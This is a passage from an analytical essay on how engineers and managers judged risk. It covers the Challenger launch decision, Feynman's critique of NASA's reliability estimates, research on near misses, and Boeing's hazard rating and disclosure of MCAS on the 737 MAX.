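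Their approach also shows the problem with asking Thiokol to prove that the seals would fail, since the evidence could show only that the risk was high. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of the six field joints held.

### The dispute over the charts

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), the statistician Edward Tufte argued that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to show why. None of their charts showed damage against temperature for every flight, and he thought a good plot would probably have stopped the launch.

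Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have the temperatures needed for such a plot. They also objected that Tufte's own plot mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and combined erosion with blow-by although the engineers' argument was about blow-by.

The testimony gives the reply some support. Mulloy confirmed to the Rogers Commission that the 53°F figure was Thiokol's calculation of the O-ring's temperature, not a reading of the air. A sound plot would have needed a similar calculation for every flight, and the engineers had only an afternoon. A hasty plot might also have hidden the effect of temperature. *The Challenger Accident* notes that participants in the teleconference lumped together damage to field joints, which depended on temperature, and damage to nozzle joints,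 which depended on the pressure of the leak check.

But Thiokol had told NASA a year earlier that cold made blow-by more likely. Both Thiokol and Marshall had plenty of time to compile the temperatures, and neither did. The fault lies more with how the two organisations used that year than with the people who drew the charts on the last afternoon.

A better plot also might not have changed the decision. It would have undermined Hardy's claim that temperature did not cause blow-by, but it would not have settled whether the secondary ring, which Marshall's managers were relying on in the worst case, would seal in the cold. Mulloy would still have had an argument for launching, because in two tests a ring had sealed at 30°F before the point at which a joint would open, though he conceded when Sally Ride asked him that the tests used a laboratory rig and not a real joint.

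### What went up the chain

The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had initially advised against launching in writing, or that its engineers still objected after the company reversed itself. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him.

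*The Challenger Accident*, from NASA's history of Marshall, takes the managers' side on several points. They believed the joint was safe, so they saw no danger to report. They had asked hard questions, as they did at any review, and Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor. When Reinartz invited objections, the Thiokol engineers who still objected kept quiet. Mulloy maintained that the launch carried essentially the same risk as every flight since the first O-ring erosion.

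The two accounts mostly fit together, because managers who sincerely thought the matter settled could still have told their superiors too little. The history is less convincing on why they told one superior and not another. Reinartz and Mulloy told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about Thiokol's concern at about 7 p.m., and at 5 the next morning they told him it had been resolved. Lucas was outside the chain of command for the launch, yet they said nothing about the seals to Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, who was in it. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager in Florida, attributed the failure to tell Aldrich to rivalry between NASA's centres, and said that Marshall had always reported such discussions before.

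The evidence of concealment is stronger against Reinartz than against Mulloy. Reinartz admitted that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. His deputy, Lovingood, had recommended on the first call that they go to Aldrich if Thiokol advised against launching, and phoned Reinartz afterwards to suggest alerting Aldrich. In Reinartz's defence, Lovingood's advice was about preparing Aldrich for a possible delay, and by 11 p.m. Thiokol was no longer asking for one.

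It is unclear whether telling Aldrich would have stopped the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. Reinartz doubted that it would have mattered, since Thiokol and Marshall had ended up in agreement. Events at 9 the next morning give Reinartz's view some support. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it could not guarantee the vehicle would be safe from ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's executives thought they were refusing to approve the launch, but Aldrich heard a qualified concern and went ahead after checking with NASA's own engineers, who were satisfied. He might have responded the same way to a brief report that Thiokol had raised a worry and then withdrawn it. A report that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch would have been harder to set aside, but McDonald seems to have been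 the only one Reinartz and Mulloy knew was still opposed.

### Who doubted, who was persuaded and who was never told

Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald doubted that the launch was safe and said so. After the teleconference, McDonald told Mulloy and Reinartz that if the decision were his, he would cancel the launch because of the seals, the ice and the rough seas. They replied that it was not his concern but that they would pass his points on. Mulloy did raise the rough seas with Aldrich.

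Some engineers at Marshall had doubts too. William Riehl, a materials engineer, wrote in his notes during the teleconference that he never expected to see Marshall want to fly when Thiokol did not. Ben Powers, a motor engineer, told his superior, John McCarty, that it was too cold and that he supported Thiokol completely. McCarty did not pass this on to Hardy, and Powers felt he could not go over McCarty's head. Hardy had asked his senior advisers not to let him make a "dumb mistake", but he did not poll all the engineers in the room. The next morning Powers told a colleague that the crew had no better than an even chance.

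Thiokol's four vice presidents changed their position, though not necessarily in the same way. The test on the cut ring seems to have convinced Mason. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed, and his testimony suggests he was more likely to have lost confidence in his objection than to have decided the cold was harmless. Mulloy and Hardy already believed the joint would work, and they got the agreement they needed from Thiokol.

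Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F, and at 5 a.m. he saw Kilminster's fax saying that the company now recommended launching. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and Richard Smith, the director of Kennedy Space Center, each told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

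## How past successes were taken as proof of safety

Before Challenger's last launch, NASA's shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. Managers had repeatedly treated those safe returns as a reason to accept the damage they found afterwards. Feynman attacked that reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the Rogers Commission's report. He wrote that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

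### Where the estimates came from

Past rocket failures gave some support to the pessimistic figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

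NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no people. They wrote in 1985 that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they had presented a requirement as an estimate.

NASA had done little to check the figure. *The Space Shuttle* (Bell and Esch, 1989) reports that until the Challenger accident, the agency managed risk through careful design and did not calculate probabilities of failure. It had tried such calculations during the Apollo programme but gave them up after they predicted many astronaut deaths. The moon landings then succeeded, which made the analysts look too pessimistic.

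Engineers disagreed among themselves as well as with managers. An independent consultant estimated that the shuttle's main engines alone would fail on 1 or 2 missions in 100. Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management estimated 1 in 100,000. Both groups of engineers knew the engines well, yet Rocketdyne's estimate of the failure rate was about one-thirtieth of Marshall's.

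### Exaggeration or sincere belief

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government that NASA was perfect so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

Feynman's later memoir in Engineering & Science (1987) describes how he asked three engineers and one manager at Marshall to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of its engines. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, who on the eve of the launch had wanted to alert the shuttle programme manager to Thiokol's worries, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he put the chance of success at "100 percent", then subtracted an "epsilon", the mathematician's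 word for a tiny amount, which he set at 1 in 100,000.

Lovingood gave this answer in front of engineers who were visibly shocked by it, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to deceive Feynman. But he also seems to have had no number in mind until Feynman demanded one. Most likely, he was sincerely confident in the engines and chose a figure to express that confidence. This account comes only from Feynman, though, and he told it as a funny story.

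Ullian's dispute also suggests that senior officials sincerely believed their safety claims. They told him to leave the explosive charges off because the shuttle was so safe that it would never fall on a city. Had they privately thought the risk was 1 in 100, they would have been knowingly endangering people on the ground, and an exaggeration meant only for Congress would have served no purpose in that discussion. The belief also spared them equipment they didn't want, so convenience may well have influenced it.

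### The O-ring "safety factor"

Feynman was harsher about the argument that reassured Thiokol's managers on the evening before the launch, which was that an O-ring could survive three times the erosion found on flight 51-C. Officials called this margin "a safety factor of three".

Engineers use the term "safety factor" differently. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its intended load without bending permanently or cracking, which allows for heavier traffic or flawed steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the intended load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands. Similarly, any erosion meant that the joint was not working as designed, so nobody could rule out that the next burn would go three times as deep.

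Thiokol's engineers derived part of their mathematical model of erosion by fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Measured erosion in those data ranged from about half to about twice what the curve predicted. If the same scatter applied to the limit Thiokol calculated in 1984, the uncertainty was far larger than the claimed margin of 0.005 inches.

Engineers often accept worn parts, and Feynman allowed for this in his criticism of the managers. He noted that the FAA was considering rules that would let engines run with small cracks, but only where engineers had tested the materials thoroughly and could calculate how fast the cracks would grow. NASA had no such knowledge of the joint.

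### What 24 flights could show

The flight record could not settle the dispute over the odds. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The table shows this chance for three values of *p*, along with the chance of at least one loss by the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost.

| True chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
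|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 64% |

Twenty-four safe flights were likely whether the managers or the engineers were right. Someone who initially thought the two camps equally likely to be right should have become only 56 percent confident in the managers after seeing that record. Even at Ullian's raw failure rate of 1 in 25, there was more than a one-in-three chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

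If the chance of failure on each flight were 11.7 percent, 24 safe flights in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. By the usual 95 percent standard, the shuttle's record therefore ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 9, but not lower ones. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to rule out rates above 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 in the same way.

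The accident was much stronger evidence about the shuttle's risk than the earlier successes were. A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives, gives a similar answer. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) describes an observer who at first considers every success rate equally plausible. After *n* successes and no failures, this observer puts the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the shuttle before Challenger, that is 25/26, or a 1 in 26 chance of disaster on the next flight. If one of *n* trials has failed, the formula becomes *n*/(*n* + 2), so after Challenger the chance of disaster rises to 2 in 27.

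That observer starts out too pessimistic. NASA had tested its hardware for years before the first flight, so a manager could reasonably have begun with much better odds. But nearly all of that manager's confidence would then have come from the engineering rather than the flights, and the O-ring damage was evidence that the engineering was wrong. Feynman also pointed out that the officials were inconsistent, because they rejected Ullian's use of past launches to estimate the risk and then defended their own figure by appealing to NASA's history of success.

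### Fine-tuning

The arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same from flight to flight. Starbuck and Milliken questioned this in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), a companion to their paper on perceptual filters. They set out three theories that people hold about what a success implies for the next attempt:

- It changes nothing, as with a coin that has just come up heads.
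- It makes another success less likely, because people grow complacent and cut back on precautions.
- It makes another success more likely, because it shows that the people and the hardware are good.

Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next, is similar to the coin example. It is slightly unfair to the managers, because a roulette player knows how many bullets are in the gun and NASA did not know its odds. Suppose a player does not know whether a six-chamber revolver holds one bullet or five. If the player survives a shot, the odds that it holds one bullet rather than five become five times what they were. The player then has good reason to worry less, even though the gun is no safer than before.

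Starbuck and Milliken mainly argued that people act on what they think a success has taught them. If a design works, its safety margin looks like waste, and managers responsible for cost and schedule press engineers to trim it. The trimmed version works too, so they trim again. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning. Each cut lowers the odds of success, and the cuts continue until a failure is serious enough to stop them. When managers believe that success proves their competence, each success can lead them to increase the danger.

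Feynman's account of the shuttle's main engines gives a detailed example of past success being taken as proof of safety. The fuel pumps' turbine blades tended to crack. NASA originally followed a rule, also used by the FAA, that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the operating time being certified. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines, and later limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running. Inspectors had found the earliest crack after that same running time, so the limit no longer included a safety factor of two. Defenders of the limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.

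Finally, NASA's engineers stopped counting cracked blades as failures, although the FAA would have counted them, and counted only broken ones. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. A perfect record is weak evidence of safety if the people who keep it can change what counts as a failure. Meanwhile, NASA planned to run the engines at 109 percent of their rated power instead of 104 to lift heavier payloads.

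### Near misses counted as successes

Seven of the shuttle's 24 successful flights had heat damage to O-rings in the field joints. Other industries have had similar warnings. According to *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, two years before Three Mile Island another American nuclear plant narrowly escaped a similar accident, and burst tyres had punctured Concorde's fuel tanks on five flights before the crash in 2000. Such lists make near misses look more predictive than they are, because they leave out the near misses that no disaster followed. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people see.

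Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's decisions led to success, in another to failure, and in a third to a mission saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed. The NASA staff, whose agency had by then lost two shuttles after a series of near misses, also treated the near miss as a success.

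A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave every participant the same failure data but gave only some an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. In another, students earned payoffs for running the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

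Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were rationally lowering their estimate of the risk, and concluded that they were not necessarily doing so. Participants felt safer even though their estimate had not changed. A manager who felt the same way could sincerely repeat an engineer's estimate and still act as though the danger had shrunk.

*Confidence Freeze* (2026) reports an experiment on a related gap between belief and behaviour. People who succeeded 90 percent of the time early on were slower to abandon a choice that had stopped working. Early success cut their odds of switching by 23 percent, and their actions more often failed to match their beliefs. The same people moved in and out of this state, so it was not a fixed trait. Early success also weakened their response to losses, but that result only just reached statistical significance.

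Most of the direct evidence on near misses comes from one group of researchers. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people took fewer precautions against a storm if they knew that earlier ones had done no harm. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the public. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) replicated the hurricane result and attributed it to greater optimism rather than a greater willingness to take risks.

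But the effect disappeared when the description of the near miss included obvious signs of harm. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people read as proof that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they read as disasters that almost happened. This fits the dispute over the soot from 51-C, which only Boisjoly's side read as a near disaster. However, the experiments changed how people read a near miss by changing its description, so they do not explain why people at NASA who saw the same damage read it differently.

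Near misses can clearly make people more confident, but they don't always, and evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. The false alarm over Bertha played only a minor part in residents' decisions about whether to leave. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious.

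### When a success is good evidence

Past success can be evidence of safety. Passengers reasonably trust airliners largely because millions of flights have ended safely. The inference is sound when the trials are independent, the conditions stay the same and engineers understand why the system works. The shuttle's record was weak on all three counts.

Trials are independent when each one gives a failure a new chance to appear. Twenty of the 24 flights had launched in similarly warm weather, at 66°F or above, so together they barely tested how the joint behaved in the cold. The record made an average failure rate above 11.7 percent implausible for flights like those NASA had already made. It did not conflict with the estimate by Dalal and his colleagues of 13 percent or more at 31°F, because no earlier shuttle had flown in such cold. The record was therefore much better evidence for the safety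 of a launch at 75°F than for the safety of Challenger's.

Understanding is the most important condition, because it tells people which changes matter. Nobody at NASA could explain why the O-rings eroded on some flights and not others, so nobody could tell whether the next flight resembled the safe ones. Feynman found a better approach in the group that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious even though no shuttle had been at risk. Testing at that stage had found only about six unexpected errors in the software's history. That record was evidence of reliability because the team had tried hard to make the software fail. Managers had nonetheless begun to suggest cutting back the tests, arguing that they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

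## How Boeing's engineers came to rate MCAS as safe

MCAS had not yet flown on airline flights when Boeing's engineers rated its danger, so they relied on a prediction that if the software pushed the nose down by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing took this prediction from FAA guidance, and much of the safety case for the design depended on it.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

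In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low, with only 17 inches between the old engines and the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains that this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Adding thrust could now pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

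The new engines also affected the wind-up turn, a high-speed test manoeuvre that the FAA requires. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, although the rules require the force to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. The company then added MCAS, which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

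The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed and when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, conditions airline pilots would not normally meet. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

### How one sensor could trigger it repeatedly

Each 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on either side of its nose. MCAS used only one of them on any flight, switching sides from one flight to the next, and did not compare the two. The US safety board, the NTSB, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), described what could follow if that sensor failed:

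1. The sensor gives a falsely high reading while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser to push the nose down. The first push lasted nine or ten seconds on the accident flights.
3. The pilots press the trim switches on their control wheels, which stop or reverse the movement.
4. Five seconds after the pilots stop trimming, if the reading is still high, MCAS pushes the nose down again.

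Trimming the aircraft does not fix a faulty sensor, so this cycle could continue until the pilots used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few activations. The FAA (2021) later listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

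Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column.

### From pilot response to hazard rating

Aircraft makers list the ways a system can fail and rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload. The FAA expects a catastrophic failure to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The rating determines how much protection the design needs. Under FAA guidance that the committee quotes, no single failed part should cause a catastrophe.

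Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if the software moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Its engineers expected pilots to treat the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency in which the motor that moves the stabiliser keeps running. The FAA presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise a runaway and complete the procedure for it within about four seconds. If they did, a false activation would mean extra work for the crew rather than a crash. A major rating did not require a second sensor, so Boeing could accept a design that relied on a single sensor.

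These sensors were known to fail. CNN, which the committee cites, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing allowed for such failures, but its reasoning held only if the crew dealt with the result.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the activation. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. A failed sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had never evaluated how all these alerts together would affect pilots' choice of procedure.

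The comparison with a runaway stabiliser was also weak. Boeing told the NTSB in 2019 that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped when pilots trimmed against it, then started again. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, an older 737 feature that also moves the stabiliser automatically.

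The FAA also asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), it reported finding no studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times, and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

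### What changed in March 2016

A year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. To fix this, Boeing let MCAS work at low speeds too and raised its maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, the delivered version no longer needed a strong g-force to activate, so a false sensor reading could set it off in an ordinary climb. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

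Boeing rechecked the hazard rating by having pilots evaluate the new version in a motion simulator, and concluded that the rating should stay the same. But it did not redo the related analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments, adequately reviewed its design assumptions, or identified how the change might add to the crew's workload. Nobody designed tests of how pilots would interact with MCAS, because nobody had marked that interaction for extra scrutiny.

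The certification rules made the gap easier to miss. The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of an older aircraft, so reviewers concentrated on the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, but a faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to move the tail. Reviewing the changes one at a time was unlikely to reveal this.

### The ten-second test

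Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption long before the redesign. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser had run away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether trained pilots would react quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should raise it to catastrophic because some would not.

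Boeing rated the failure hazardous during that manoeuvre. It recorded this result, in nearly the same words, in six versions of an internal coordination sheet between July 2015 and June 2018. According to the sheets, a pilot's "typical" reaction took about four seconds. If the reaction took more than ten seconds, the failure was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast, but with training and teamwork it was hazardous.

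The sheets made the result sound more reassuring than the email had. The email reported four seconds as the faster of two reaction times, but the sheets presented it as typical and treated the slower pilot's result as a separate "slow reaction time scenario". Boeing may have had other sessions to draw on, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes only these two results. The rating also depended on training pilots to recognise the problem, but most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

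The test is limited evidence about the crashes because it involved only two pilots and a manoeuvre, the wind-up turn, that airline crews do not fly with passengers aboard. It also took place more than three years before the redesign. It does not prove that the "major" rating for normal flight was wrong. But a test pilot taking part in a hazard assessment was probably better prepared for the fault than an airline crew just after take-off. If even one such pilot needed more than ten seconds, Boeing had good reason to test more pilots, with all the alarms sounding.

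### Questions about bad data and repeated activation

Boeing's engineers noticed both weaknesses that later combined in the crashes. On 17 December 2015, one of them asked by email whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS misbehave, or whether the software did some checking. The engineer was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf.

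The same engineer raised a second concern in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed. The engineer thought the software's "ratchiness" was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended entering the problem in Boeing's tracking system. Two exchanges followed:

- On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack or speed data were faulty. A colleague replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". This was wrong, as both crashes showed.
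- On 16 June another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a matter of safety or of certification. The reply, four days later, was that it was probably not a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

At a meeting on 22 June, the participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS activated, which they called an easy fix, and saw "no real requirement violation". They also discussed a falsely high sensor reading. They decided that other systems would react to it too, and that the effect of MCAS would be "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests.

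The remark about other systems shows that the group's members knew a bad sensor would set off the stick shaker, but they took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later concluded that such alerts made the fault harder for crews to diagnose.

Boeing told the House committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. In December 2018 it told the FAA that they had considered repeated activation "no worse" than a single one. That would be true only if pilots fully corrected each push before the next began, because whatever they left uncorrected added up. Investigators for the Indonesian report found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

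The distinction between safety and certification seems to have affected which problems Boeing's engineers noticed. Some of them described their process to the Joint Authorities Technical Review as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. An engineer who thinks this way will ask whether a problem breaks a rule, and may not look further if it doesn't.

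### What the programme's leaders understood

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. The presentation they saw was titled "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation", so it introduced the stronger MCAS as the solution to a handling problem.

In May 2020 Teal told the House committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he had not known that it relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. Leverkuhn had not known about the ten-second result either, though he understood in general that a slow response to some faults could be catastrophic.

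Both men had an interest in saying this, since ignorance is easier to defend than approving a known danger. But their account fits how Boeing worked. Although Teal was responsible for the aircraft's design, testing and certification, no engineers reported to him directly, and specialists settled the June 2016 questions among themselves.

Teal still defended the aircraft after both crashes. Asked whether it had been safe at certification, he answered that "by defining and delivering and certifying the aircraft, it has been determined as safe". He may well have believed this. But his confidence came from Boeing's completion of the process, much as Jesse Moore's had come from NASA's readiness reviews. Because Teal had not learned how MCAS could fail, completing the process gave him little evidence about MCAS itself.

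### Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a faulty sensor without naming MCAS. It told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and keep the electric trim switched off for the rest of the flight. The FAA was in effect relying on crews to prevent another accident while Boeing worked on new software.

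The FAA also did a formal risk analysis using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The committee titled its account of that analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, repeated the charge against both Boeing and the FAA in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

The remaining risk depended on how often a sensor would fail and how often a crew would then lose control. The directive could reduce only the second, and there was little evidence about how much. By then, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on two Lion Air flights of the same aircraft, the one that crashed and one the day before. The earlier crew survived, but only after several activations and with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Two flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would lose control,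 but they gave little reason to expect that pilots would respond almost automatically.

The FAA could reasonably expect pilots to do better once it had warned them, and the second crash partly supports this. The warning helped the Ethiopian crew identify the problem, but not soon enough for them to recover. They discussed the cutout switches after the second MCAS activation and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, contrary to the directive. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

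In a draft review dated 8 February 2019, the FAA's Boeing oversight office noted gaps in what the company had told it about MCAS but identified no violations of FAA rules. On 13 March, three days after the second crash, the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and decides on interim measures after a fatal accident.

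### Boeing's defence

Boeing argued that it had followed accepted practice, telling the NTSB that it took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance and used them on all its models. Koenig and Krisher's *Safety board* also reported Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure.

The international panel supported part of this defence. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules when they decided which requirements applied to the MAX, and Hart wrote that the standards for pilot response had served the industry well for decades. An engineer could therefore reasonably start from the four-second assumption. But those decades of experience came largely from simpler aircraft, and the panel questioned whether the standards still suited systems in which one fault can set off many alarms.

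Boeing also did less than the guidance called for. According to the NTSB, manufacturers could assume pilots would respond correctly only if, among other conditions, they designed controls and warnings to minimise pilots' mistakes. Federal rules required the safety analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive. The industry had known for years that its methods of assessing human error were weak, since a joint study with the FAA had reported in 2002 that they were not "very satisfactory".

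Blaming the pilots is less convincing. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. On all three flights where a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, including the one that landed safely, the crew responded differently than Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the plane and what these crews experienced.

### What the engineers could sincerely have believed

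Before March 2016, an engineer could have fairly good grounds for believing that MCAS was safe. The system was weak, it operated only in rare conditions, and FAA guidance supported the assumption about pilots. The ten-second result was a reason for doubt, but mainly for the people who had seen the email or the coordination sheets.

After the redesign, Boeing's engineers needed new evidence that MCAS was safe. The engineer who wrote that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty was probably sincere, since a false answer to a colleague's technical question would have served little purpose. But the answer was wrong about a basic feature of the design, and nobody seems to have checked it. The engineer who mentioned a "large mistrim" had described much of what later happened in the crashes, but most likely set the problem aside because they expected pilots to use the cutout switches in time.

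It is unclear whether the authorised representative who had asked about the single sensor was satisfied with the answers. The specialists at the June meeting could sincerely have believed that a crew would cope, because the industry had long assumed it and their own pilots agreed. But they had no test showing that a crew could cope with the other alarms sounding.

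## What Boeing withheld about MCAS, and who knew

While Boeing's specialists were working out how dangerous MCAS was, other employees were deciding how to describe it to the FAA, airlines and pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a "culture of concealment" at the company and gave three main examples: Boeing kept the existence of MCAS from pilots, did not disclose that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the fleet, and never shared the test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

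The committee's majority staff wrote the report, and they stated its headline finding more confidently than some of the text. They acknowledged that Boeing was not required to share the ten-second result, though they called its silence "inconceivable and inexcusable". They also found it hard to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone about the test and the manuals or only showed poor judgment.

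At least four of Boeing's FAA-authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result. The committee inferred that Boeing was keenly aware of its importance because it appeared in six versions of an internal document, but engineers may have copied the entry from one version to the next. The evidence that Boeing deliberately withheld information is stronger for some other items.

### The training target and the money behind it

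Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training for such a move, called "differences training," from Level A, where reading a bulletin can be enough, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer.

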